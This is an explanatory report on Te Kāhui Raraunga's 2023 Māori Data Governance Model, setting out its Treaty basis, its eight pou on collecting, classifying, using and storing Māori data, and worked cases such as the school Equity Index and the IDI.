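# Te Kāhui Raraunga's Māori Data Governance Model (2023)

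## What is the Māori Data Governance Model, and what does it rest on?

The Māori Data Governance Model (the Model) is a 2023 report on how New Zealand's public service should govern data from, about or connected to Māori, the country's Indigenous people. Seven authors wrote it. Its publisher, Te Kāhui Raraunga, is a charitable trust and the operational arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, through which iwi (tribes) deal with the government over data. The national forum of iwi chairs set up the group at Waitangi in February 2016. According to Science for Technological Innovation's *Maori Data Futures Report 2018* (2018), iwi wanted to make better use of data for their own development and to raise the matter with the Crown (ministers and their departments).

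*Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023) addresses two audiences. The first is ministers, policy advisers and the officials who make decisions about Māori data. The second is iwi, hapū (subtribes), whānau (families) and Māori organisations that keep their own registers or want data that the government holds. The Model's scope is the public service, though Kukutai and colleagues think universities and the rest of the public sector could adapt it. It also covers what agencies buy from outside, including cloud services and AI products such as facial recognition tools.

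The *Māori Data Governance Model* argued in 2023 that Māori put more into government data than they get out of it. Māori are more likely than other groups to deal with government agencies, so they appear in more datasets. Yet agencies often do not collect the data Māori organisations need for their own planning, and those organisations struggle with the cost and technical work of accessing the data that does exist. *Mana Raraunga*, a guide to data sovereignty from New Zealand's national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, attributes the over-representation to socio-economic inequity, because people who need more help from the state leave more records with it. Kukutai and colleagues, citing the Auditor-General, also rate the public sector's data management and governance in general as relatively immature.

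### Māori data, sovereignty and governance

The Model defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information or knowledge that is about, from or connected to Māori, including data on population, place, culture and environment. The word "digitisable" makes the definition broad, since it would include a chant that nobody has yet recorded. The definition would also cover a hospital's record of a Māori patient and, presumably, a water-quality reading from a river to which a hapū has ancestral ties.

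Māori data sovereignty means the inherent rights and interests of Māori in the collection, ownership and application of Māori data. Māori data governance means the principles, structures, accountability mechanisms, laws and policies through which Māori exercise control over that data. The Māori Data Governance Model broadly describes a situation in which Māori have these rights but lack the governance needed to exercise them.

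In most policy writing, "data sovereignty" means only that data is subject to the laws of the country where it is stored. Royal Society Te Apārangi gives the example of Australian data on a server in New Zealand, which is subject to New Zealand's rules. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network that researchers and practitioners formed in 2015 and 2016, distinguishes this idea from two others. Indigenous data sovereignty puts data under the law of the nation it came from, which can be a tribe, and Māori data sovereignty puts Māori data under Māori governance. A ministry could meet the ordinary definition by keeping every file in Wellington and still give Māori no say over their data.

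The Model also differs from ordinary data protection in who holds the rights. Privacy law protects individuals, and Royal Society Te Apārangi notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 has no provision for groups. Māori data sovereignty also covers collective rights, so a hapū may have a claim in data about its members even if no individual member has a complaint. But Kukutai and colleagues say in a footnote that non-Māori may still use Māori data, under conditions that the Model is meant to make explicit.

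### From the 2019 agreement to the 2023 text

The Model grew out of the Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement between the Data Iwi Leaders Group and Stats NZ, the national statistics agency. Karen Vercoe signed for the iwi leaders and Liz Macpherson for Stats NZ on 30 October 2019, after several years of talks. The cover letter to Stats NZ's *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021) describes it as the first agreement of its kind between iwi-Māori and the Crown. The agreement's purpose, as quoted in West's *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025), is to realise the potential of data to make a lasting difference to outcomes for iwi, hapū and whānau.

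"Mana ōrite" means roughly equal authority. As the letter explains the agreement, each party must hear and consider the other's views and give them "equal explanatory power", accepting the other's knowledge system and worldview as equally valid in decisions made within the relationship. For example, an argument from genealogy should not carry less weight than one from sampling theory merely because statisticians are more familiar with sampling theory. The phrase alone does not give either party a veto or a budget.

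The same iwi group later signed a separate agreement with the Department of Internal Affairs, which runs government digital services, and its text helps show how the group understands the idea. The *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021) uses the same phrase about explanatory power and adds that the relationship supplements each iwi's own relationship with the Crown rather than replacing it. The parties settle disputes face to face, according to tikanga (Māori custom and rules about the right way to act). The department "may" provide resourcing, which is not a firm commitment.

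Work on the Model began in 2020 with wānanga, meetings for discussion and deliberation. Three took place online, and two in person at the end of the year. Kukutai and colleagues say senior representatives of 16 public service agencies took part. Stats NZ's *Co-designing Māori data governance* lists 13 agencies on the government side, including the police, the tax department and the ministries of health, education and justice. The Māori side included Te Mana Raraunga, the New Zealand Māori Council, the Māori Women's Welfare League and a national Māori pandemic group.

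The participants agreed that iwi and hapū have sovereignty over their own data. They also wanted an approach led by Māori values, proper funding, and someone to lead on Māori data across government, possibly a Chief Māori Data Steward. They expected to need legislation in the long run.

A working group of Māori and government members then took over. The Māori members reviewed the reports of the 2020 meetings and data governance frameworks from New Zealand and abroad, and wrote the Model in regular online meetings. The government members supported this division of labour and looked into what would help or hinder the Model inside the system. Stats NZ had earlier defined success as a model "created by Iwi Māori and the Crown", but the result is closer to a Māori statement of expectations on which officials commented. That probably explains why the text is blunter than an interdepartmental draft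 would have been. It also means that agencies did not commit themselves to the wording by taking part.

### The double-hulled canoe

The 2020 meetings also produced the project's organising image, the waka hourua, a double-hulled ocean-going canoe. One hull stands for the Māori world and the other for the government, and each carries its own data, technology and skills. Between them sits a house whose roof represents te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Māori text of the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. Lashings tie the hulls to the sails. The canoe sails straight only if the hulls are balanced, and Kukutai and colleagues say they are unbalanced because nearly all the investment has gone into the government's hull.

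The Māori Data Governance Model describes two tasks. Within government, the existing data system has to become what the Model calls a Tiriti-led system, in which Māori share power over the Māori data it holds. Outside government, iwi and hapū need a mana motuhake data system, one that Māori run themselves. The Model calls the first task "governance of data" and the second "data for governance", a distinction it takes from Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues. It holds that some Māori aspirations should not have to fit inside government institutions, however well a reformed ministry might look after iwi data.

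Nearly all of the Model concerns the first job. Te Kāhui Raraunga left the second to a third phase, in which it expected Māori to receive the resources to build the independent system.

### The argument from te Tiriti

The Māori Data Governance Model rests its case mainly on te Tiriti, rather than on good administration or the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which New Zealand endorsed in 2010. It does use the Declaration, arguing that the rights to self-determination and self-government set out there mean little to a people without sovereignty over its data. But as West says, such international instruments are not always enforceable domestically.

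Te Tiriti lets the Crown govern. In return, Article 2 guarantees iwi and hapū tino rangatiratanga (roughly, full chiefly authority) over their lands and all their taonga, which are treasured things both tangible and intangible. Kukutai and colleagues base the model on the further premise that, in a modern setting, taonga include data.

The Māori Data Governance Model cites the Waitangi Tribunal for support. The Tribunal is a standing commission of inquiry that hears claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty, and most of its recommendations do not bind the government. In its 2011 report on the Wai 262 claim, the Tribunal concluded that the Māori language and mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge) are taonga, and that the government must therefore actively protect them.

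Ten years later, on 18 November 2021, the Waitangi Tribunal released its findings on a trade pact (claim Wai 2522), the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership. The Tribunal found that mātauranga extends to Māori rights and interests in the digital domain, and that the Crown has "a heightened duty" to protect them because the field changes so quickly. It also faulted the government for playing down the risks to Māori in the agreement's rules on cross-border data flows, as Royal Society Te Apārangi reports.

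Active protection requires the Crown to act to the fullest extent practicable, rather than simply avoid interfering. Kukutai and colleagues see this duty as extending to Māori data in the private sector, because the government can use regulation and procurement terms to influence how companies treat that data.

Article 3, which promises Māori the same rights as British subjects, is the basis for the argument from equity. Under this article, the Cabinet Office's guidance has policymakers consider whether a proposal aims at equitable outcomes and how it looks from the standpoint of tikanga. The Māori Data Governance Model matches Article 2 to the hull representing the independent Māori system, and Article 3 to the hull representing the Tiriti-led system inside government. Royal Society Te Apārangi divides the articles differently, placing the duty to protect taonga in Article 3.

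The argument is weakest where it moves from knowledge to data. Kukutai and colleagues acknowledge that the Tribunal did not specify which kinds of data are taonga in their own right, yet the Model treats Māori data as a taonga and defines it very widely. A recording of an elder reciting a genealogy needs no further argument, because it is mātauranga in digital form. It is much harder to argue that a Māori electrician's tax return is a taonga. Royal Society Te Apārangi says that Māori data is a taonga because it is integral to mātauranga, but whether that is true of a tax return is the point in dispute.

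The Māori Data Governance Model has a better argument, based on use. It says data includes knowledge beyond mātauranga that Māori need in order to exercise authority, guardianship and kinship, and to pass these on. An iwi can hardly govern itself without knowing how many members it has, where they live and what they earn, so a tax return matters as one row in a table that the iwi needs. This argument covers a great deal of administrative data. It seems to support access to the table, and a say in how agencies build it, more strongly than authority over each row.

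The Tribunal also held that how governments regulate the digital domain may affect the integrity of the Māori knowledge system as a whole. If so, the Crown must take care when it writes the general rules, whether or not a particular dataset is a taonga. In its guidance, the Cabinet Office asks officials whether Māori consider any aspect of an issue to be a taonga. Māori opinion is evidence under that test, and a fair amount of it was gathered at the 2020 meetings.

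So the universal claim is the Māori Data Governance Model's own extension of the Tribunal's findings. A reader who rejects it can still accept much of what follows, because the Crown owes the electrician equitable treatment under Article 3 whatever the status of the tax return. The Model also says that some kinds of data need more specific protection because of their sensitivity, value or context of use.

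### What the Model contains

The model's top level is a vision, *Tuia te korowai o Hine-Raraunga*, paired with the English phrase "Data for self-determination". The Māori words speak of binding together the cloak (korowai) of Hine-Raraunga. In a small example of Māori data governance, the report leaves out the story and genealogy of Hine-Raraunga because, according to a footnote, they are not suitable for wide distribution outside the Māori world.

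Six desired outcomes follow:

- the right services, at the right time, in the right way
- better decision-making, both shared and autonomous
- a trusted and safe data system
- data that drives iwi and Māori economies
- support for whānau to flourish
- stronger connections to identity, place and the Māori language

The Māori Data Governance Model calls these measurable goals, though some would be hard to measure as written. The first comes with a concrete rule that nobody should have to give up data to get a service they need.

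Five values, an authority layer and eight pou, or pillars, sit below the outcomes, and the pou contain the practical directives. The authority layer covers the leadership, policies and laws that would oblige agencies to act. The authors warn that without it the Model risks becoming voluntary guidance. They intend agencies to work on all eight pou together, so that no agency invests in collecting data while neglecting to protect it. They do not prescribe steps, so each agency has to work out what the directives mean in its own setting.

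The Māori Data Governance Model presents its five values as an expression of tikanga. The values are in English, partly so that officials could use them easily and partly to avoid confusion with the Māori-language values in the Mana Ōrite agreements.

"Nurture data as a taonga" means treating data as an ancestral gift that people hold in trust for their descendants, rather than as a commodity to extract, which is the common view. "Be accountable" is based on the idea that all data comes from somewhere or someone, so whoever holds it has entered a relationship and must answer for it. "Put iwi-Māori data in iwi-Māori hands" requires agencies to do this in ways that are tika (correct) and keep people safe. "Use data for good" sets avoiding harm as the minimum. "Decolonise data systems", the most political of the five, means ending extractive practices, dismantling the structures that keep Māori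 dispossessed of their data, and returning control to Māori.

The Māori Data Governance Model deliberately has no separate pou (pillar) for ethics. According to the Model, organisations tend to use data ethics to win the trust of the people who supply data, comply with regulations and guide decision-makers towards fair use. The Model takes a broader view, in which ethics is concerned with maintaining good relationships between Māori and the Crown, people and their environment, and individuals and the groups they belong to. It therefore makes its five values the ethical foundation of all eight pou, so an agency cannot treat ethics as complete once it has set up an ethics committee. However, auditors have no single heading under which to assess ethics, and agencies can easily overlook a duty spread across eight pou.

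### Older and neighbouring frameworks

Much of this clearly derives from six principles that Te Mana Raraunga issued in October 2018: rangatiratanga (authority), whakapapa (relationships), whanaungatanga (obligations), kotahitanga (collective benefit), manaakitanga (reciprocity) and kaitiakitanga (guardianship). The Tertiary Education Commission's *The principles of Māori data sovereignty* reproduces them in full. The Model's definition of Māori data governance matches Te Mana Raraunga's almost word for word.

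The principles set out what Māori are entitled to, and the pou group the resulting work into tasks a department would recognise. West has published one mapping between them, but two of its three headings for the principles, "Leadership and Decision-making" and "Policy and Legal", are not among the eight pou and fit the authority layer better. The matches below are an interpretation based on the wording of the principles and the titles of the pou, and other readers might pair them differently.

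| Pou of the Model | Closest part of the 2018 principles |
|---|---|
| 1. Data capacities and workforce development | Collective benefit: develop a Māori data workforce |
| 2. Data infrastructure | Authority: store Māori data in New Zealand whenever possible |
| 3. Data collection | Reciprocity: free, prior and informed consent |
| 4. Data protection | Obligations: balance individual rights, including privacy, with those of the group |
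| 5. Data access, sharing and repatriation | Guardianship: store and transfer data so that Māori can act as its guardians |
| 6. Data use and reuse | Reciprocity: avoid analysis that stigmatises or blames Māori |
| 7. Data quality and system integrity | Relationships: record where data came from and why; use categories that serve Māori needs |
| 8. Data classification | Guardianship: Māori decide which data is restricted (tapu) and which is open (noa) |

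The general principle of authority, that Māori have the right to control Māori data, corresponds to the authority layer above all the pou rather than to any single pou.

The frameworks abroad most similar to the Model are the CARE principles and Canada's OCAP principles. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Members of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, wrote it as a companion to FAIR, the standard for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. West describes FAIR as centred on data and CARE as centred on people and purpose. A dataset can meet the FAIR standard even if the people it describes have no say in its use. CARE sets out high-level principles for Indigenous peoples everywhere, while the Model addresses one government and is detailed enough to cover the tasks of its departments.

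First Nations in Canada had been asserting OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) for more than two decades when the Model appeared. The First Nations Information Governance Centre looks after the principles. The Model reports several meetings with the Centre's strategy team and credits it with inspiring the pou. The Centre's task is different, because its mandate is to build up First Nations' own data capacity region by region, which is work for the Māori hull of the canoe. In 2020 Canada's federal government allocated CA$73 million to a national First Nations data governance strategy with semi-autonomous regional centres at its core. New Zealand's comparable system was still a plan for the third phase in 2023.

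## What does the Model ask of agencies that collect, classify and use Māori data?

Each pou includes key actions for agencies and guiding questions for officials. Classification is numbered last, as Pou 8, because it applies across the other seven. In practice an agency would have to start with classification, since it cannot apply the other pou until it knows which of its data is Māori data. It then needs staff who can handle that data (Pou 1) and rules for collecting it (Pou 3) and using it (Pou 6).

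### Deciding what is Māori data

Kukutai and colleagues want a classification to do much more than mark a record as Māori or not. An agency should be able to tell from it:

- whether something is Māori data, and whether that holds in every context
- whether it has special significance for particular iwi or hapū, as genealogies and records of iwi affiliation do
- whether it is for Māori, about Māori or by Māori
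- whether it needs special protection, such as encryption or storage in a Māori-controlled facility
- whether it could generate income
- whether disclosure or misuse would carry a greater risk of harm

The Model also lists mistakes for officials to avoid. They should not assume that one universal logic fits all data, hand the job to a contractor who does not understand the Māori world, or treat fuzzy categories as clear-cut. They should not separate data from the people and places it comes from. They should also not confuse Māori data with the data Māori need, since an iwi planning a health service may need figures for the whole population as a comparison. They should not rate data as more or less Māori, or exempt a dataset because the Māori share of it falls below a cut-off.

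The ban on cut-offs means that in practice the Model would reach most of the data the government holds about people, though Kukutai and colleagues do not spell this out. Almost any dataset about the general population includes Māori, including tax records, hospital admissions and the register of driver licences. Deleting the ethnicity column would not exempt a dataset, because under the Model data from Māori people is Māori data with or without a label. An agency could try to apply the Model only to the Māori rows, which might work for giving an iwi a copy of its members' records. But an agency usually stores a database in one place and trains an algorithm on all of it.

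This is less extreme than it sounds if agencies then grade the data by sensitivity, so that a genealogy gets strict protection and a licence renewal date gets very little. But without a cut-off, agencies must rely entirely on grading to decide which data needs strict protection, and the Model does not supply a grading scheme, as writing one was beyond the project's scope. Its key actions for Pou 8 are to fund an all-of-government classification framework "with urgency", to put it into use, and to give all Māori data culturally appropriate metadata (descriptive information attached to the data).

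No such framework appears to exist yet. The Government Chief Digital Office's *Sharing Māori data*, guidance for agencies that share data with outside parties, refers them for help with classification to Pou 8, which states that the framework still has to be written. West's November 2025 survey of Māori data tools does not list one either. Meanwhile, agencies are working out their own definitions of Māori data, the piecemeal approach that Kukutai and colleagues wanted to prevent. Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development, has a working definition very close to the Model's. MFAT, the foreign ministry, has its own detailed definition in its *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024). The Ministry of Social Development (2025) said in response to an official information request that it did not currently define Māori data but was working on a definition.

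An agency can improve its metadata without waiting for the framework, by recording where data came from, why it was collected and who was involved. In an Archives New Zealand survey that the Model cites, only 39% of 214 public bodies had identified information they held that was important to Māori. Many of them would have struggled to answer the first guiding question under Pou 8: "Does this organisation have a process to identify Māori data?"

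The Model's example of good practice is the Traditional Knowledge label, which comes from Local Contexts, an initiative that began in the United States. A community writes the label, and a library or archive attaches it to digitised heritage in its collection. The community might use the label to explain that a recording is sacred, that only women should hear it, or that people should use it only in a certain season. This lets the community attach its own rules to material it does not possess. The label does not block access, so it depends on institutions and users respecting it.

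### Staff who can recognise bad data

The first key action under Pou 1 is for an agency to review its own data practices and train the employees who work with Māori data. The review should look for "BADDR" data, an acronym that Kukutai and colleagues take from Maggie Walter, a Palawa (Aboriginal Tasmanian) scholar. BADDR practices:

- **B**lame Māori for poorer outcomes, or treat the dominant group as the ideal
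- **A**ggregate data so that important aspects of Māori identity and life disappear
- **D**econtextualise, by looking at people and families apart from their social and cultural setting
- start from a **D**eficit, implying that Māori are inherently lacking
- **R**estrict access to Māori data by keeping it under the control of official institutions

The example is a 2010 report by the Ministry of Social Development. Its analysts wanted to know how many adult offenders had earlier been in contact with the child welfare service, and how much these people cost the government. They hoped to identify "high-cost, high-harm" clients early and save money by intervening. They did not use case notes or information about the children's circumstances.

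The analysts did not include ethnicity in their models, but Māori still featured disproportionately in the results because they are heavily over-represented in the justice system. Kukutai and colleagues object that the report treated costly individuals as the problem and ignored well-documented causes of crime, including exclusion and failures by the state. The report did recognise the benefits of early help, and a child might well benefit from an intervention that a cost model recommended. The case shows how an analysis can single out Māori without naming them, though it does not establish that any particular child was harmed.

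Such analyses became much easier with the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), which Stats NZ formally established in 2011. The IDI is a research database of linked records about people and households, drawn from government agencies, surveys and some outside organisations. Stats NZ removes names and addresses and encrypts identifying numbers, but the records stay linked, so a researcher can follow an anonymous person from school to hospital to prison. By 2023 more than 1,000 projects had used Stats NZ's microdata (records on individuals). The IDI was built partly to help the government spend where it would save money in the long term. Many early projects concerned children "at risk", among whom Māori were again over-represented.

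Kukutai and colleagues think the remedy is cultural safety rather than cultural competency. Competency is mostly about knowledge of another culture and sensitivity towards it, while cultural safety requires an organisation to examine its own power and the harm its habits can do. An analyst could pronounce iwi names correctly and still have written the 2010 report, which measured children by their future cost to the prison service. A culturally safe ministry would have asked why it was using that measure.

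The other key action is to support the training of a diverse Māori data workforce. Hiring more Māori analysts without changing their jobs would not be enough, partly because Māori staff often do unpaid cultural work for their employers on top of their own roles. The Model favours projects such as Te Mana Whakatipu, in which iwi collectives ran part of the field collection for the 2023 census, with funding for training. This was the first time Stats NZ had let iwi lead part of an official statistical exercise.

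### Collecting less, and with support

Kukutai and colleagues compare data collection to gathering seafood, where custom governs what people take, how they take it and for whom. Before an agency collects anything, it should check whether existing research answers the question. They argue that it often does, but that action is lacking. If the agency needs new data, it should collect the minimum, for a clear purpose. It should not keep unused data "just in case" unless public records law requires it.

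Under the Model, any new collection of Māori data must serve at least one of the Model's six outcomes and have the explicit support of at least one collective Māori rights-holder, meaning a group such as an iwi or hapū with rights in that data. Agencies should also check that their categories let Māori break the data down in useful ways, and find a consistent way to convert figures for administrative districts into figures for iwi territories. One guiding question is whether the data is "essential to achieving our wider objectives".

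The support of one collective is an odd standard. An agency running a survey in a single valley would know whom to ask. For a national enrolment form, though, an agency could satisfy the wording with a letter from one friendly iwi while several others objected, and the Model has no rule for this. But requiring every iwi to agree would block most national collections, including ones many Māori want. The condition makes most sense as a check that at least some Māori want the data to exist.

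Te Kupenga, a Stats NZ survey of Māori wellbeing, would easily meet the Model's requirements. Māori had campaigned for years for data of this kind, and Māori researchers, communities and iwi had substantial input into the design. More than 5,000 Māori adults took part in 2013. The survey asked people whom they counted as whānau, whereas earlier official studies had used the household as a proxy. The answers showed that the proxy was poor, so policies based on it may have limited relevance to whānau. Stats NZ repeated the survey in 2018 but had no plans for a 2023 survey when the Model was published.

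In another contrast with the Model, the Ministry of Social Development changed its contracts in 2016 so that non-government organisations had to hand over data on individual clients to receive funding. Some of these organisations dealt with family violence, and none could opt out. The Privacy Commissioner's inquiry in 2017 found that the ministry had not clearly explained why it needed the information or who would receive it, and had not properly considered alternatives. People who needed help might have stayed away, or given false details that would have made the data less reliable. Services that protected their clients' privacy risked losing funding. The ministry dropped the requirement.

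Both exercises asked for personal information, and Te Kupenga asked about family life in some depth. They differed in who shaped the questions and whether anyone could explain what the answers were for.

### What counts as consent

Pou 3 and Pou 6 both rest on free, prior and informed consent, which means that a person or a collective agrees without pressure, before the act, and with adequate information. The idea comes from Indigenous peoples' rights over projects that affect them or their territories. It is harder to apply to data than to land, because a mining company can usually find out whose land it wants to mine, but it is much less clear who should consent to the use of a record in a hospital database.

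The Model distinguishes several kinds of consent. Besides individual consent, it describes collective consent, which rests with a group and suits data such as a genealogy, because nobody can disclose their own without also disclosing information about their relatives. Time-bound consent expires, although agencies increasingly keep data indefinitely. Bundled consent covers several uses, so a person who needs a service may have to accept later sharing that they would have refused if asked separately.

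Kukutai and colleagues regard consent as a continuing negotiation. They ask whether children can revoke their parents' consent when they grow up, and who decides after a person dies, but leave both questions open. They do say that agencies should attach metadata showing what people agreed to and flagging data that nobody may share or link, and should publish this information. When an agency merges datasets, the flags should stay with each component. Otherwise data that people gave for one purpose disappears into a larger file and researchers use it for another.

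This standard is much stricter than the Privacy Act 2020, which usually lets an agency collect personal information without consent if the information is necessary for a lawful purpose connected with the agency's functions. The agency must normally take reasonable steps to tell the person why it is collecting the information. The Model also requires the agency to get agreement, sometimes from a group, and to seek it again for a new use.

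The clearest conflict is over research. The law allows agencies to use personal information for statistics and research without consent, and Kukutai and colleagues say this exception "conflicts directly" with free, prior and informed consent. The IDI consists entirely of reused data. It relies on "social licence" instead of consent, which means assuming that the public accepts what Stats NZ is doing. Boey, Campbell-Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Just because we can, does it mean we should?*, note that public awareness of the IDI is low. This weakens the assumption considerably, since people can hardly approve of a database they have not heard of. The paper also describes an alternative from Te Mana Raraunga, a "cultural licence" that iwi and other Māori Treaty partners would grant through mandated bodies. This might be the most realistic form of collective consent for a database covering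 millions of people.

A serious practical objection to the Model's standard is that the benefit system would be unworkable if claimants could withhold details of their income. In its 2022 data strategy, the Ministry of Social Development promised clients more choice "where possible" but warned that in many areas they would have none. The Ministry has to check who is entitled to a benefit and guard against fraud, and it has standing agreements to share information with other agencies.

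For research, an opt-in IDI would probably represent some groups badly, perhaps including Māori with the most reason to distrust the state, because people who refuse consent are unlikely to be a random sample. A similar problem arose in the 2018 census, which missed more than 30% of the Māori population. Stats NZ filled the gaps with other government data, and iwi technicians then worked with Stats NZ on methods for estimating iwi populations from what was available. A strict consent rule might have made much of this work impossible.

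The Model allows exceptions to consent. An agency that does not obtain consent should have a clear, explicit and carefully considered justification, involve Māori in the decision and make the justification readily available to the people the data came from. The key action is also softer than the surrounding text. It tells agencies to "aim for" free, prior and informed consent and, at a minimum, not to share data that people gave on the explicit understanding that it would not be shared. Elsewhere Kukutai and colleagues write that consent must come before any use or sharing. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and only the softer one looks workable for a tax department. The Government Chief Digital Office takes a similar position, asking agencies to build the consent process into new collections and to consider extra controls where earlier consent was unclear.

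Properly collected data can still be used to answer a bad question. The 1991 census included a question about iwi affiliation for the first time in nearly a century, which gave iwi leaders useful information. In 1996 a researcher, J. D. Gould, used the census data to rank the 16 largest iwi by socio-economic indicators. He suggested that Ngāi Tahu came first because of their long exposure to Europeans, and that Tūhoe and Waikato came last because of remoteness or resistance to European ways. Kukutai and colleagues call this argument spurious. Their second key action under Pou 6 is therefore to "ask the right questions", and one of the guiding questions is whether the agency needs more analysis.

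### Algorithms

The remaining key action is to create structures for designing and running algorithms responsibly. In 2023 the main instrument was the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary commitment that 27 agencies had signed. Signatories rated each algorithm by the likelihood and impact of an unintended bad outcome, and had to report publicly on those with moderate or high risk. The Charter mentioned Māori explicitly only once, in a promise to embed a Māori perspective in the development and use of algorithms. Kukutai and colleagues doubted that there was a single Māori perspective to embed, and could not see how anyone would check whether agencies had kept the promise. A review of the first year found that many signatories were unsure how to put the principles into practice. The government also set up a Data Ethics Advisory Group in 2019, but according to the Model it had not met since October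 2020.

The Model proposes three minimum rights for Māori:

- to know whether their data is being used to develop or train machines or algorithms
- to be free from data practices that are deceptive, manipulative, coercive or discriminatory and that cause harm, whether or not anyone intended it
- to interrogate and influence the practices that affect them, including operational algorithms

To support these rights, Kukutai and colleagues suggest a government-wide register of algorithms that might adversely affect Māori, written in plain language on an easy-to-find website. Te Kāhui Raraunga was still asking for a public register and an overhaul of the Charter when it released a separate AI framework in October 2025, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*.

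### A worked case: the school Equity Index

The Equity Index is a useful test because its aim is benign. Since January 2023 the Ministry of Education has used it to give more money to schools whose pupils face greater socio-economic barriers. The index replaced the decile system, which sorted schools into ten bands using five census measures of the areas where pupils lived.

The index uses IDI data on the pupils themselves. According to the Model, it has 27 variables, including dealings with prisons, youth justice, the welfare system and the children's ministry. The Ministry of Education gives 37 in *The Schooling Equity Index*. The ministry changed the method several times during development, so the Model's figure may refer to an earlier version.

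The Ministry of Education explains the calculation in *How the Equity Index works*. A statistical model uses data on children who went through school over the past 20 years to estimate how various circumstances at different ages affected their results in the first two levels of NCEA, the national school qualification. The Ministry then applies the model to the same circumstances in the lives of pupils enrolled in the last three years. Averaging the results by school gives each school a number between 344 and 569, and a higher number means greater barriers.

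The index falls short of the Model's standard on consent. Pupils never opted in. Much of the information came from their families' dealings with agencies for other reasons, and the ministry relied on social licence to reuse it. But an opt-in version might work against the index's purpose. If the families with the most difficult histories declined, their schools would look better off than they were and could lose money. So the better route under the Model is a justified departure from that standard, decided with Māori and explained publicly. The Data Ethics Advisory Group (2019) had recommended something close to this, advising the ministry to consult iwi "as a matter of priority" and to consult children on the indicators. The ministry also commissioned a review from its ethics adviser. In data.govt.nz's *Navigating ethical dilemma in education data*, the adviser lists consent and Māori data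 sovereignty among the concerns raised, and reports that the ministry considered the recommendations and addressed them where possible.

The index's purpose is easier to defend. It uses deficit data much like that behind the 2010 report, but here a record of hardship brings a child's school more money. Kukutai and colleagues complain that the ministry uses the findings only to adjust funding and does not investigate why these circumstances go with low achievement. That seems fair, although it criticises what the government has not done rather than the index.

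RNZ's *Māori students less likely to achieve University Entrance* reports a ministry study that shows why the causes of achievement gaps matter. Māori pupils left school without NCEA more often than European pupils, 18% against 7%, but the gap disappeared once the analysts accounted for socio-economic factors. A gap remained for University Entrance, and the ministry could not explain it. NZCER's *Te Kura Māori o Ngā Tapuwae*, a case study of one Māori school, concludes that the school's equity funding is insufficient to fully address equity or mana motuhake outcomes.

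On algorithmic effect, the Ministry of Education does reasonably well with the right to know, since it publishes the method and the variables. It does less well with the right to interrogate. Schools could ask for a review of their decile, but the ministry explains in its *FAQs* that they cannot do so for their index number. It argues that the old review survey could not cover so many variables, and that individual data and yearly updates largely remove the need for reviews. Better data does reduce errors, but schools and pupils still have no formal way to challenge one they suspect.

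The advisory group wanted ethnicity among the variables, and the underlying model does use it, according to Education Counts, the ministry's statistics site. Including ethnicity could direct more money to schools with many Māori pupils, but it could also suggest that being Māori is itself a barrier to achievement, which is close to what the Model means by deficit data. Iwi might reasonably accept that risk in return for the funding, but under the Model the ministry would have to ask them.

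## Where should Māori data be kept, who may see it, and who answers for misuse?

The Model's other four pou concern data that an agency already holds. Pou 2 covers the systems that store and move the data, Pou 4 its protection, Pou 5 who may see it and who should get it back, and Pou 7 its quality and the consequences of misuse.

### Central and distributed storage

Government data tends to collect in a data lake, one large store that depends on a single trusted keeper. Kukutai and colleagues prefer distributed and decentralised storage ("DaD"), in which many independent organisations each hold their own data and share it under agreed rules when there is a reason to. They do not mean blockchain, which they associate with a heavy environmental footprint. They note that New Zealand already runs its elections in a decentralised way.

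Under Pou 2, agencies should share decisions about data infrastructure with Māori, fund distributed systems that Māori run, and invest in green and Māori-owned cloud providers. The shared decisions would include whether to expand the IDI or put it to new uses, and whether to shut down systems that do harm. One guiding question is "Is the data infrastructure too centralised?"

The main example is Te Whata, a web platform that Te Kāhui Raraunga designed for iwi and launched in 2020. It offers census, education, health and other figures for more than 100 iwi and related groups, and iwi staff can log in to rearrange the data around their own plans. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the Ministry of Health supplied vaccination figures for very small areas, and iwi used them to decide which streets to concentrate on. The platform now carries 2023 census data by Māori descent and iwi affiliation,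 according to Stats NZ's *Census Release Of Iwi Data A Significant Resource For Te Whata*. Te Whata is only a partial example of decentralisation because iwi control how they present and interpret the figures, but the underlying records mostly stay with the agencies that collected them.

The COVID Tracer app is also a mixed example. It decentralised contact-tracing data by keeping it on each person's own phone, and contact tracers saw it only if the person agreed to share it. Anyone with the technical knowledge could inspect the source code. But Kukutai and colleagues add in a footnote that the registration data was stored on Amazon servers in Australia, which worried some Māori. Because this data was centralised offshore, an agency would have to ask the guiding question about each kind of data separately.

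The Model argues that a system is much harder to compromise severely if its data is not all kept in one place. This is right about the worst case, since a single break-in at a data lake could expose the whole population, while a break-in at one hapū's server exposes only that hapū. But break-ins may not be rarer, because every site needs software updates, backups and someone to notice intruders, and a small trust can afford less of this than a ministry can. In RNZ's *Head in the clouds?* (2022), the entrepreneur Ben Tairea described iwi, land trusts and marae (communal meeting grounds) that keep data on small computers, sometimes in people's houses. That gives them control, but a burglary or house fire could be serious if they had no second copy. The Model gives no breach figures comparing the two designs.

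Te Kāhui Raraunga's own storage network, Te Pā Tūwatawata, avoids some of these weaknesses. It launched in May 2026 with seven physical sites and room for 11 petabytes (11 million gigabytes), according to NBR's *Māori data finds its fortress*. Its principal advisor, Erena Mikaere, told RNZ (2026) that the service encrypts data both in storage and in transit, and that only the group that deposited the data has the keys. A thief who stole a disk would therefore be unable to read the files. Security then depends on the keys, and a group that lost them would presumably lose its archive.

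Kukutai and colleagues also want agencies to account for the environmental impact of storage, and suggest collecting less data and deleting what nobody needs. They see New Zealand's high share of renewable energy as a reason to build green data centres there. However, large data centres generally use less energy per task than scattered small servers, so decentralising storage may make it less green. Lack of space is a more immediate reason to delete data in the IDI. RNZ (2025) reported that in November 2025 Stats NZ told researchers their main workspace had 1% of its capacity left and asked them to delete old tables.

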